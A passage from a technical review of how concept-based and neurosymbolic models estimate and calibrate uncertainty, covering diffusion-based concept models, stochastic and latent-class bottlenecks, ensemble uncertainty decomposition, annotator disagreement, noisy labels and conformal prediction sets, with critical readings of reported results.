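Neurosymbolic diffusion models keep the separate probabilities but use them repeatedly. All concepts start masked, meaning their values are hidden. At each step, the network receives the image and the values filled in so far, and outputs a separate probability for each concept that is still masked. The program draws values for some of these concepts, keeps them, and repeats until none are masked.

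On the XOR task with images of a 0 and a 1, the network can begin by giving each digit a probability of 0.5 of being a 1. If the program draws a 1 for the first digit, the network can use that value in the next step and assign a probability of 1 to the second digit being a 0. Over many samples, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each come up half the time, and matching digits never occur. The process as a whole can therefore represent the dependence between the digits, even though each step assumes they are independent.

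Diffusion models normally learn from complete examples. The training program masks each value with a probability $t$, which it draws at random between 0 and 1, and the network learns to restore the hidden values. Here the training data contain no concept values, so van Krieken and colleagues have the model generate its own. At each step, the program draws many candidate assignments and prefers those that come closest to giving the correct label. If $c$ is the resulting assignment and $c^t$ is its masked version, the loss is

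$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{-\tfrac{1}{t}\sum_{i}\log p(c_i \mid c^t, x)}_{\text{concepts}} \;\underbrace{-\sum_{j}\log \sum_{c' \text{ gives } y_j} p(c' \mid c^t, x)}_{\text{label}}\Big] \;\underbrace{-\,H\big[q(c \mid x, y)\big]}_{\text{entropy}}.$$

- The concept term trains the network to restore the masked values.
- The label term is the usual sum over assignments, except that the network also sees the values that are not masked. If the label has several parts $y_j$, such as the four driving actions, each has its own sum.
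- The entropy term favours variety in $q$, the distribution from which the model draws its own training assignments. Without it, the model could generate the same reading every time and become certain of it.

With equal weights, this loss is an upper bound on $-\log p(y \mid x)$. In practice, the researchers had to adjust the weights. On the MNIST tasks, they gave the label term a weight of 1, the entropy term 1.6 and the concept term 0.0000015, so training probably depends mostly on the label and entropy terms.

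Computing the exact entropy requires too much computation, so two approximations were tried, both based on the network's output when every concept is masked. The conditional version measures variety only among concept assignments that give the correct label. The unconditional version measures variety among all assignments, so it also favours uncertainty about concepts that the labels determine.

| | DeepProbLog | BEARS | Diffusion, unconditional | Diffusion, conditional |
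|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, concept accuracy | 43% | 43% | 79% | 71% |
| MNIST-Half, concept ECE | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| MNIST-Even-Odd, concept accuracy | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20% |
| MNIST-Even-Odd, concept ECE | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The BEARS column shows the version built on DeepProbLog. Its MNIST-Even-Odd figures differ slightly from the original ones because van Krieken and colleagues re-evaluated the runs.

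Calibration on MNIST-Half improves greatly only with the conditional entropy. With the unconditional version, the ECE is 0.38, about the same as for BEARS, but this probably reflects underconfidence, whereas the ECE of BEARS reflects overconfidence. A model that is right 79% of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.21 on average.

An accuracy of 20% on MNIST-Even-Odd is close to the best that the labels can justify. The training sums allow six readings of each digit, and a model that divided its probability equally among them would be right about 17% of the time, with a confidence of about 0.17. On MNIST-Half, an equal division among the three readings would give an accuracy of about 62%. The model with conditional entropy scores somewhat higher, so it probably gives more weight to the correct reading.

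The results are less impressive on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images. The diffusion model has a concept ECE of 0.19, compared with 0.16 for BEARS and 0.39 for DeepProbLog. Its concept F1 is 0.19, the same as for BEARS, and its label F1 is 0.62, compared with 0.61 for BEARS. The diffusion model's main advantage over BEARS on this task is that it needs one extractor instead of 20.

For unseen combinations of digits, van Krieken and colleagues report the same concept ECE, 11.17% ± 1.35, for the conditional version on both MNIST-Half and MNIST-Even-Odd. One figure was probably copied from the other task by mistake, because concept accuracy on these combinations is 62% on one task and 14% on the other, and the mean and standard deviation are very unlikely to both match to two decimal places. The paper doesn't show which figure is wrong, so neither is good evidence of calibration on unseen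 combinations until someone corrects the error.

The same experiments show why a user should not read the concepts one at a time. The standard procedure applies the rules to each sampled assignment and then picks the most common label. On MNIST-Half, this gives the right sum for 99% of test pairs with digit combinations seen in training. Picking the most common value of each digit separately and adding those values reduced accuracy to 60%. On MNIST-Even-Odd, the same change reduced it from 99% to 25%. So a display that lists the most probable value of each concept can show a combination to which the model assigns almost no probability.

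### Adding knowledge to an independent extractor

The extra rules that Song and Hoehndorf use, which they call axioms, also link the concepts, although the extractor itself stays independent. One axiom might be that a red and a green light are not on at once. Each assignment $c$ gets a weight $w(c)$, which is 1 if it satisfies every axiom and smaller if it violates some. Training then maximises

$$\log \frac{\sum_{c \text{ gives } y} p(c \mid x)\, w(c)}{\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, w(c)}.$$

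Suppose an extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "green light" 0.8, and the axiom gives "both" a weight of 0.1 and every other combination a weight of 1. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives "both" a probability of 0.72. After weighting and rescaling so that the total is 1, this falls to 0.20. The probability of a green light is now 0.29 if there is a red light and 0.80 if there isn't, so the two concepts are no longer independent.

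As on MNIST-Add, the axioms improve concept accuracy more than calibration. On the six-concept version of BDD-OIA, the method has a better concept F1 than BEARS with three members (0.36 against 0.29) but a worse ECE (0.35 against 0.18). The pattern is the same on MNIST-Half, where F1 is 0.40 against 0.30 and ECE is 0.26 against 0.12.

The formula helps explain why overconfidence remains. If the extractor is completely certain of one assignment and that assignment gives the correct label, the numerator and denominator each contain the same single term, so the ratio is 1 however small the assignment's weight is. The axioms can steer the extractor away from a shortcut early in training, but they have no effect on the loss once the extractor is certain of that shortcut.

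The reported ECEs are also for the extractor's own output, before the axioms adjust it. On MNIST-Add, choosing the most probable assignment after applying the axioms and the predicted label raised concept F1 from 0.50 to 0.92. The adjusted probabilities might also be better calibrated, but Song and Hoehndorf did not report an ECE for them.

The method also depends on good axioms. Randomly deleting some of them gradually reduced concept F1, and adding an axiom that favoured a shortcut moved the model towards that shortcut.

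### Joint models trained on annotated concepts

With concept annotations, a model can give calibrated probabilities for each concept even if it ignores dependence between concepts, but multiplying those probabilities can still give the wrong probabilities for combinations. Suppose a photograph leaves it unclear whether a bird belongs to a species with both a yellow body and a yellow crown or to one with neither. A probability of 0.5 might be right for each concept, but a model that treats them as independent would also give a probability of 0.5 to the bird having exactly one of them.

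The stochastic concept bottleneck models of Vandenhirtz and colleagues represent such links with a multivariate normal distribution. For each image $x$, the extractor predicts a mean $\mu(x)$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma(x)$ for the concepts' raw scores $\eta$. The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns each score into a probability:

$$\eta \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x), \Sigma(x)\big), \qquad P(C_i = 1 \mid \eta_i) = \sigma(\eta_i).$$

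Covariance between two concepts' scores makes the concepts more or less likely to occur together. Variance in a concept's score moves that concept's probability closer to 0.5. For example, a fixed score of 4 gives a probability of 0.98, but a score with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 gives an average probability of about 0.87.

The probability of a complete assignment is an integral over all possible scores. It has no exact formula, so training estimates it by averaging over random draws. The loss combines the negative log of this estimate with the label loss and a penalty that discourages unnecessary links between concepts. A simpler version of the model learns one covariance matrix for all images.

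Vandenhirtz and colleagues measured calibration on CUB, on synthetic data with known dependencies, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The concept labels for CIFAR-10 come from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The comparison includes a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. The table shows the ECE averaged over the separate concepts and ten runs.

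| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concept bottleneck | 0.0244 | 0.0493 | 0.2238 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0325 | 0.0711 | 0.2355 |
| Autoregressive bottleneck | 0.0273 | 0.0607 | 0.1354 |
| Stochastic, one covariance matrix | 0.0233 | 0.0288 | 0.2010 |
| Stochastic, covariance for each image | 0.0185 | 0.0222 | 0.1557 |

The stochastic model with a covariance matrix for each image is the best calibrated on both photo collections, but the gain on CUB is only 0.006. On the synthetic data, the autoregressive model is better calibrated, though even its ECE of 0.135 is large, and it predicts about 15 times more slowly. The CIFAR-10 result measures agreement with CLIP's labels, which may differ from what a person would see.

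Predicting a covariance matrix for each image takes much more computation as the number of concepts grows. The 112 concepts in CUB require 6,328 numbers per image. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, shorten training by adding a covariance module to an existing concept bottleneck model and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On CUB this took about 12 minutes, instead of more than two hours to train a stochastic model from scratch. They evaluated accuracy and the effect of correcting concepts, but not calibration. Because the mean scores stay fixed, the added variance can only move each concept's probability towards 0.5, which should improve calibration if the original model was overconfident.

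Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaces the normal distribution with a mixture of $K$ independent models:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x) \prod_{j} p_k(c_j \mid x).$$

Each component $k$, called a latent class, represents a typical combination of concepts, such as black wings with a black body. The extractor predicts the weight $\pi_k(x)$ of each class from the image. Concepts are independent within a class, but uncertainty about the class makes them dependent overall. Two classes would be enough for the XOR example, one for (0, 1) and one for (1, 0). With enough classes, a mixture can represent any distribution over yes-or-no concepts, and its probabilities have an exact formula.

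Park retrained the earlier models for comparison and added CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs and 892 concepts.

| Model, concept ECE | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concept bottleneck | 0.0242 | 0.0517 | 0.0416 | 0.2233 |
| Stochastic, covariance for each image | 0.0179 | 0.0235 | 0.0167 | 0.1549 |
| Latent class | 0.0109 | 0.0097 | 0.0147 | 0.1178 |

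The latent class model has the lowest ECE on all four datasets. On the synthetic data, its ECE is also lower than the 0.1354 that Vandenhirtz and colleagues reported for the autoregressive model. Adding latent classes to a concept embedding model reduced its ECE on CUB from 0.031 to 0.008 and on CIFAR-10 from 0.075 to 0.014.

The difference is much larger for complete assignments. On CUB, the average of $-\log p(c \mid x)$ is 16.63 for the hard bottleneck, 9.17 for the stochastic model and 1.21 for the latent class model. These averages correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 1 in 17 million, 1 in 9,600 and 30% for the true values of all 112 concepts together.

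CUB's species-level annotations make this result look better than it is, because they contain at most 200 different concept assignments. Park allowed up to 200 latent classes and initialised them by grouping the training images by their annotated concepts. The model can therefore predict a whole assignment by recognising the species, or a group of similar species, without detecting each feature in the photograph.

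CIFAR-10 is a better test in this respect, because CLIP labelled each image separately. The average of $-\log p(c \mid x)$ on this dataset is 49.4 for the hard bottleneck, 37.3 for the stochastic model and 33.2 for the latent class model. Park also tested the effect of changing only the number of latent classes. Increasing it from one, which makes the concepts independent, to 200 reduced the average from 44.0 to 33.2. The accuracy of individual concepts rose only from 86.2% to 86.5%, so nearly all the benefit was in predicting which concepts occur together.

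## Telling an ambiguous input from an ignorant model

Suppose a restaurant review says "The waiter was efficient, I suppose", and a model gives the concept "service was good" a probability of 0.6. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) use this review sentence in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* to show that the same probability can describe two different situations.

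The sentence may be ambiguous. If 60 out of 100 readers would take it as praise, then 0.6 is the best answer, and training on thousands of similar sentences would not change it. This is aleatoric uncertainty. Or nearly all readers might agree about the sentence, but the model was trained on too few phrases like "I suppose" to predict how people read them. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more training examples would move the probability towards 0 or 1.

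If the model is uncertain because it was trained on too few hedged sentences, its developers should annotate more of them, and in the meantime any competent reader can judge this one. If readers disagree about the sentence, asking another reader won't resolve the disagreement, so it is better to show the user that opinions differ or to leave the decision to whoever is responsible for it.

Calibration does not distinguish an ambiguous input from an ignorant model. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 sentences a 0.6 probability of describing good service, and one random reader judges each sentence. If every sentence splits opinion 60–40, about 600 readers will say the service was good. About 600 will also say so if 600 sentences are clear praise and 400 are clear complaints, but the model cannot tell them apart.

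### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

The most common way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to compare several predictors of the same concept. For $M$ predictors with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives this decomposition of the entropy:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

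The aleatoric part is how unsure the members are individually, and the epistemic part is how much they disagree. Two ensembles can both average 0.6 for "service was good" and still split very differently:

| Predictions of the five members | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

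The two parts of the formula don't always measure what their names suggest. Five networks trained on the same reviews may all output 0.6 for a phrase because it appears in none of those reviews. The formula then counts their shared ignorance as ambiguity. Training the networks to disagree, as BEARS does, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a condition under which the aleatoric part can be trusted. Among the sentences that receive the same set of predictions, those predictions must match the spread of the true shares of readers who see praise. For the second set in the table, this means that 98% of readers see praise in 60% of the sentences, and 3% do in the other 40%. The aleatoric part then equals the average true ambiguity of those sentences. Checking this takes more than one annotation per sentence,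 because a single annotation can't show whether readers would disagree.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports several objections to using the epistemic part as a measure of ignorance, including that it doesn't reach its maximum under complete ignorance. For example, it is only 0.19 when the members' predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but 0.69 when half the members output 0 and the other half output 1. The paper also cites evidence that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty do little better than chance when the inputs are truly ambiguous, which is when the distinction matters most.

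It recommends using variance instead of entropy. For the second ensemble, the total variance of 0.24 splits into 0.02 within the members and 0.22 between them.

### Uncertainty from a single network

Some designs avoid the cost of an ensemble by having one network output an uncertainty score along with each concept. In *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) describe ProbCBM, which represents each concept of an image as a normal distribution in a vector space. Two learned anchor points, $z^+$ and $z^-$, stand for "present" and "absent". The program draws points $z$ from the distribution, computes

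$$p(c = 1 \mid z) = \sigma\big(a\,(\lVert z - z^- \rVert - \lVert z - z^+ \rVert)\big)$$

for each, where $a$ is a learned positive number, and averages the results. A point closer to the "present" anchor gives a probability above 0.5. The uncertainty score is the size of the distribution, and a penalty during training keeps it from shrinking to a point.

Kim and colleagues want their uncertainty score to reflect ambiguity in the image, such as a tail outside the frame. They sorted the CUB test data into ten groups by uncertainty, and the more uncertain groups had lower accuracy. Concept accuracy was 95.6%, the same as for an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

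However, two of their examples suggest that the score also reflects other things. In one, ProbCBM assigns high uncertainty to whether a picture contains the digit 1, although a person can see that it doesn't. Training hid random parts of the pictures, so the network may have treated a missing digit like a hidden one. In the other, ProbCBM is uncertain about the horns and spots of a deer that visibly has neither. The training annotations gave every deer the same concepts, including horns and spots, so this uncertainty comes from the annotation scheme.

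Evidential models take a different approach. In 2024, Gao, Gao and colleagues, in *Evidential Concept Embedding Models*, applied one to photographs of skin disease. For each concept, the network outputs a number $\alpha$ for evidence that the concept is present and a number $\beta$ for evidence that it is absent, both at least 1. These define a Beta distribution over the concept's probability, with

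$$\text{probability} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2$, the probability is 0.6 and the uncertainty is 0.4. With $\alpha = 60$ and $\beta = 40$, the probability is still 0.6, but the uncertainty falls to 0.02. This looks like the distinction we need between a model with little evidence and one with plenty of evidence for a 60–40 split.

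The training loss prevents the network from distinguishing ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones, because it penalises evidence for the wrong answer. If 60% of the annotations for a certain kind of image mark a concept as present, evidence for either answer is sometimes penalised. The average loss is lowest at roughly $\alpha = 1.6$ and $\beta = 1.2$, however many such images the network is trained on. That gives an uncertainty of about 0.7, so a familiar but ambiguous image gets a similar uncertainty to an unfamiliar one.

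The method improved concept prediction. With 22 annotated concepts, its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for ProbCBM and 0.69 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. AUC here is the chance that an image with a concept scores higher than one without it. Gao and colleagues attribute the gains partly to better calibration, but they don't report calibration error.

They also trained a version on concept annotations from a vision-language model and used high uncertainty to find concepts that this model handled badly. Correcting those concepts, with 50 positive and 50 negative examples per concept, raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.79. The score is therefore useful for deciding which concepts to check, even though it mixes two reasons for doubt. *ReCBM* (2026) also predicts Beta distributions and uses the uncertainty to revise doubtful concepts based on related ones.

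### Separate heads for ignorance and ambiguity

Mukherjee and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by estimating them with different parts of the model. Their system, CREDENCE, passes a text through a pretrained language model and feeds the result to five small networks called heads, each of which predicts every concept. The heads differ in size and in how many of their units are randomly switched off during training, which makes their predictions more likely to differ.

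For each concept, CREDENCE produces:

- the average of the five probabilities, which a linear inference layer uses to predict the label;
- an interval from the lowest probability to the highest;
- the variance among the five probabilities, as the epistemic uncertainty;
- the output of a separate head, as the aleatoric uncertainty. This head learns from records of annotator disagreement.

*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) also uses a separate output for annotator disagreement, but trains the epistemic output on the model's errors instead of measuring disagreement among heads.

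Mukherjee and colleagues tested CREDENCE on CEBaB, the restaurant reviews with four annotated concepts. They measured the rank correlation between epistemic uncertainty and label errors, and between aleatoric uncertainty and how often annotators chose "unknown" for a concept. The names in brackets are the language models that process the text. The AUROC column shows how well epistemic uncertainty separates wrong labels from right ones. It was calculated for this report from the error correlation and the label accuracy.

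| Method | Label accuracy | Correlation with label error | AUROC for label error | Correlation with "unknown" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 70.4% | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| ProbCBM | 70.6% | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Ensemble of concept bottlenecks | 71.0% | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Deep ensemble | 71.1% | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| CREDENCE (DistilBERT) | 68.2% | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
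| CREDENCE (RoBERTa) | 71.6% | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| CREDENCE (DeBERTa) | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

A correlation of 0.25 with error is weak. An AUROC of 0.66 means that if we pick one wrong label and one right label at random, the right one will have the higher uncertainty about a third of the time. This is only slightly better than the baselines. On GoEmotions, a dataset with 28 emotions, the DistilBERT version's correlation with error was only 0.09.

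These are also errors in the label, not in the concepts. The test averages the variance over all four concepts and compares it with whether the review's predicted sentiment is wrong, so it doesn't show whether the model is more likely to be wrong about a concept when the heads disagree on it.

In one of the paper's examples, a review praises the lobster and complains about the service, and the model gets the overall sentiment wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues say the individual sentiments are clear but hard to combine. But the heads only predict concepts, and a single inference layer combines them, so disagreement among the heads doesn't measure that difficulty.

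#### What the aleatoric head learns

The correlation of 0.74 is much higher than any baseline's, but the baselines did not train on "unknown" annotations. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed the aleatoric head from the RoBERTa version, its correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.36, the same as the ensemble of concept bottlenecks. An unsupervised alternative reached 0.52. Most of the advantage therefore comes from training the model on the kind of annotation it is tested against.

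The test also measures something other than disagreement, because "unknown" in CEBaB means that the review expresses no view. If a review never mentions noise, all five of Abraham and colleagues' crowdworkers should choose "unknown" for noise, making the unknown rate 100% although nobody disagrees. If three choose "unknown" and two choose "positive", the rate falls to 60% but disagreement increases.

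The head may therefore have learned mainly to detect when a review doesn't mention an aspect. Its results fit this interpretation, as the correlation rises from 0.72 for food, where 25% of the annotations are "unknown", to 0.83 for noise, where 76% are. Reviews with high aleatoric uncertainty also average 4.2 words, compared with 12.1 for the rest, and short reviews mention fewer aspects. The correlation is only 0.41 on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, and 0.18 on GoEmotions, the two other datasets with several annotators per text.

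#### What the intervals mean

An interval from 0.55 to 0.70 for "service was good" is only the lowest and highest of five predictions, though it looks like a range that probably contains the true value. If all five heads learned from the same unrepresentative reviews, the true share of readers who see praise could easily be 0.3. The method doesn't set a probability that the interval contains the true value, and the experiments don't measure how often it does.

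The width also depends on the number of heads. On the same training data, it averaged 0.08 with three heads, 0.11 with five and 0.20 with 20. Mukherjee and colleagues report a width of 0.03 for a single head, although its lowest and highest predictions should be identical. Interval widths are therefore comparable only between models with the same number and kind of heads.

### Routing by the kind of uncertainty

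CREDENCE's routing rules turn the two scores into instructions. They call a score high if it is above the median, which sorts the reviews into four groups:

| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Instruction | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | trust the model | 78.8% |
| high | low | collect training data | 56.6% |
| low | high | send to a person for review | 85.7% |
| high | high | decline to answer | 65.3% |

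The model is more accurate on the reviews that the rules send to people than on those it handles alone. Following the rules would mean paying people to check the more accurate predictions while accepting a 21.2% error rate on the automated ones. Mukherjee and colleagues reply that the group sent to people is for cases where people may legitimately disagree, even if the model matches the majority. This defense depends on the aleatoric score measuring disagreement, but on CEBaB it probably measures missing information.

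Epistemic uncertainty provides nearly all the useful information about which labels are likely to be wrong. If the groups are about equal in size, label accuracy is 82% when epistemic uncertainty is low and 61% when it is high. At either level, labels are more accurate for reviews with high aleatoric uncertainty, so a user who only wanted to avoid mistakes would do better to ignore the aleatoric score.

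Cutting at the median also labels half the reviews uncertain, however good the model is. One example in the "decline" group has an average variance of just 0.005, so the heads typically differ from their average by about 0.07. It would make more sense to use annotated reviews to choose cut-offs that give automated answers the accuracy they need. Developers would also need to test the instruction to collect data by adding similar reviews to the training data and checking whether the errors in that group go away.

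Mukherjee and colleagues also argue for separating the scores with an experiment on CEBaB, but its results are hard to interpret. Correcting the concepts with the highest aleatoric uncertainty raised label accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, while correcting those with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised it by 6.4. They say they corrected the top five concepts, but CEBaB has only four. Correcting all four would give the same accuracy whichever score ranked them, so the experiment must have differed from its description.

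### Which answer counts as correct

All these tests need a correct answer to compare with. When annotators disagree, researchers usually take the majority's answer, which can make an ideal model look badly calibrated. Suppose annotators split 60–40 on each of 100 sentences, and a model gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.6 each time. Its accuracy is 100% but its confidence is 0.6, so its ECE is 0.4. To reduce its ECE, the model would have to output a confidence higher than the share of annotators who agree. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) uses this problem to argue against measuring calibration with majority answers.

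*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the model's output with the label of a randomly chosen annotator. The model that outputs 0.6 then has an ECE of about 0, as it should.

They use artificial data in three clusters, one of which splits annotators 70–30, to show how much the choice matters. They adjusted a trained classifier by temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities more or less extreme. Fitting the constant to majority answers reduced the ECE against those answers from 3.3% to 1.1%. But the ECE against individual annotators rose from 6.3% to 9.6%, because the adjustment made the classifier more confident about the inputs that people disagree on.

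In Tao and colleagues' experiments on images and text, fitting the constant to one randomly chosen annotation per example worked as well as fitting it to the full distribution of answers, so a fix does not require many annotators per input. Across the whole dataset, single annotations preserve the information about disagreement that taking the majority discards. These experiments used final labels, but the same reasoning applies to any concept that people judge differently.

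Other concepts have a true answer that annotators can get wrong, such as whether an X-ray shows a bone spur. For these, the vote share may not be the right probability either. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains that a 60% vote share is calibrated only if the majority is right in 60% of such cases.

Suppose five radiologists are each right 80% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and see as many X-rays with a spur as without. If three of them report a spur and two don't, the probability that there is one is 0.8. The probability that the majority reported a spur is 1, and the probability that a radiologist picked at random from the five did is 0.6. Anyone reporting concept calibration should say which of these probabilities they mean.

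### When the annotations are wrong

Careless annotation can look like ambiguity. Suppose annotators get "red wing" wrong 20% of the time at random. A network that fits their answers well will output 0.8 for a bird whose wings are plainly red. Every member of an ensemble will output 0.8, so the decomposition will classify the uncertainty as aleatoric, although better annotation would remove it.

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped concept annotations in the CUB training data. Flipping 10% of the annotations lowered label accuracy by 16.6 percentage points, and flipping 40% lowered it from 74.3% to 4.0%. The damage was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. With 20% of annotations flipped, accuracy was 66% on these concepts and 99% on the others.

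The model's uncertainty only partly helped to locate the damage. Among the badly affected concepts, those with higher entropy tended to lose more accuracy, but the others showed no consistent pattern. With 20% of annotations flipped, correcting the five most uncertain concepts raised label accuracy from 50% to 71%, while correcting five random ones raised it to 56%.

Annotations written by language models raise the same problem. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that existing methods train on these annotations without considering how uncertain they are.

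#### Learning from preferences instead of fixed answers

Penaloza and colleagues try to make training less sensitive to wrong annotations. Their method adapts preference optimisation, which developers use to train language models on comparisons between better and worse answers. At each step, the program draws a concept value from the model's prediction. If the value differs from the annotation, training treats the annotation as the better of the two and raises its probability; otherwise nothing changes. On average, this multiplies the ordinary update by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives the annotated value.

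Wrong annotations provably change this update less than the ordinary one, each compared with its error-free version. But the proof relies on the new updates being smaller, which they also are when the annotations are correct, so it is weak evidence that the model will learn the right concepts, and the experiments are better evidence.

The most realistic test flipped CUB annotations more often where the original annotators had been less sure, from 10% at the highest confidence rating to 40% at the lowest. Preference training raised label accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3% and concept AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. On CUB without added errors, it raised AUC from 0.94 to 0.95. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.86.

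Label accuracy could stay high even when concept predictions were poor. In another test, Penaloza and colleagues altered 40% of the groups of related concepts, for example by changing a wing's colour from red to brown. With preference training, label accuracy was 78.0%, but concept AUC was 0.70. They trained the extractor and the inference layer jointly, so leakage may explain the high label accuracy.

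The smaller updates also affect calibration. If a share $q$ of the annotations for some kind of image say that a concept is present, ordinary training settles at a probability of $q$. By Penaloza and colleagues' formula for the average update, preference training settles where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

When 90% of the annotations say "present", the model should therefore output only 0.75, and when 80% do, it should output 0.67. This keeps the images in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUC, but it makes the model underconfident. It may be one reason the preference-trained model gives "white underparts" a probability of 0.71 on a clear photograph of a white-bellied bird, while the ordinary model gives 1.00. Penaloza and colleagues noticed that their model is more uncertain about most concepts and see this as an advantage where the image is unclear. Squaring the model's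 odds would undo the distortion if the formula held exactly.

Covering the bird's belly then lowered the ordinary model's probability to 0.01 and the preference-trained model's to 0.53. The better answer is 0.01 if the concept means that white underparts are visible in the photograph, but if it describes the bird itself, 0.01 is badly overconfident and 0.53 is much more sensible.

Penaloza and colleagues covered random parts of CUB images and recorded how uncertainty changed for concepts the model had predicted correctly. Uncertainty responded better with preference training than with ordinary training, by a margin they call "modest", and the increases were spread over more concepts. ProbCBM's uncertainty hardly changed.

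Kim and colleagues had found the opposite. When they covered a square in the centre of each image, ProbCBM's uncertainty rose on more images than that of an ordinary concept bottleneck model, with or without dropout. The two tests cover different parts of the image and score the ordinary model's uncertainty differently, and either difference could affect the ranking. Both measure only changes in uncertainty, so neither shows whether the probabilities were calibrated once part of the bird was hidden.

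## Sets of concepts with a guaranteed chance of containing the truth

The chance that an interval reported by CREDENCE contains the true value is unknown. Conformal prediction solves this problem by turning a trained model's scores into a prediction set, a list of candidate answers that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses in advance, such as 90%, called the coverage. The model does not have to be calibrated, or even good, because a worse model produces longer lists.

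### How the method works for one concept

Conformal prediction needs a calibration set, which is a collection of $n$ examples with known answers that the model did not train on. For the concept "pedestrian", the steps are:

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the model's output badly, such as 1 minus the answer's probability. If the extractor gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.8, "yes" scores 0.2 and "no" scores 0.8.
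2. Compute the score of the true answer for every calibration image and sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a miss rate $\alpha$, and use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 99 images and a miss rate of 10%, this is the 90th score. Statisticians call such a cut-off a quantile.
4. For a new image, list every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

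If the threshold is 0.7, a pedestrian probability of 0.8 gives the set {yes}. A probability of 0.6 gives {yes, no}, because the two answers score 0.4 and 0.6, both below 0.7. If the threshold were 0.3, that second case would give an empty set.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the new one could have come in any order with equal probability. The true answer's score on the new image is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the 100 scores. It falls within the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%, or more if there are ties. In general,

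$$P(\text{the set contains the true answer}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

### From one concept to all of them

Rules act on complete concept assignments, so the sets for single concepts have to be combined. The simplest way is to take every combination of the listed values. If seven of ten yes-or-no concepts have one listed value and the other three have both, the combined set contains eight assignments.

The combined set misses the true assignment whenever any of the single sets misses. If the set for concept $j$ has a miss rate of $\beta_j$, the total miss rate is at most $\beta_1 + \dots + \beta_k$. With ten concepts, a miss rate of 1% for each keeps the total at or below 10%.

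A miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 calibration examples per concept. With 99, the threshold is the highest score. With 98, the threshold would be the 99th score, which does not exist, so the method has to list both values for every image. The 21 concepts of BDD-OIA would need at least 209 examples each.

Adding the ten concepts' 1% miss rates guarantees a combined coverage of at least 90%, even if no two concepts miss on the same image. If the concepts miss independently, the coverage is $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4%, which is close to that bound. If they all miss on the same images, the coverage is 99%, and the sets are larger than a 90% guarantee requires.

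### Making the concepts and the label agree

The label can have a conformal set too, but it may contradict the set of concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues designed COCOCO, a method applied after training, to meet three requirements:

- Consistency: every listed concept assignment leads to a listed label, and every listed label follows from a listed assignment.
- Coverage: both sets have a guaranteed chance of containing the truth.
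- Conciseness: both sets are as short as possible.

Suppose a model adds two handwritten digits. Its conformal sets are {6, 7} for the first digit, {5} for the second and {12, 13} for the sum. The possible pairs are (6, 5), which adds to 11, and (7, 5), which adds to 12. COCOCO removes (6, 5) because 11 is not in the set for the sum, and it removes 13 because neither pair adds to it. This leaves the digits (7, 5) and the sum 12.

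In symbols, let $\Gamma$ be the set of concept assignments and $\Upsilon$ the set of labels. The revision is

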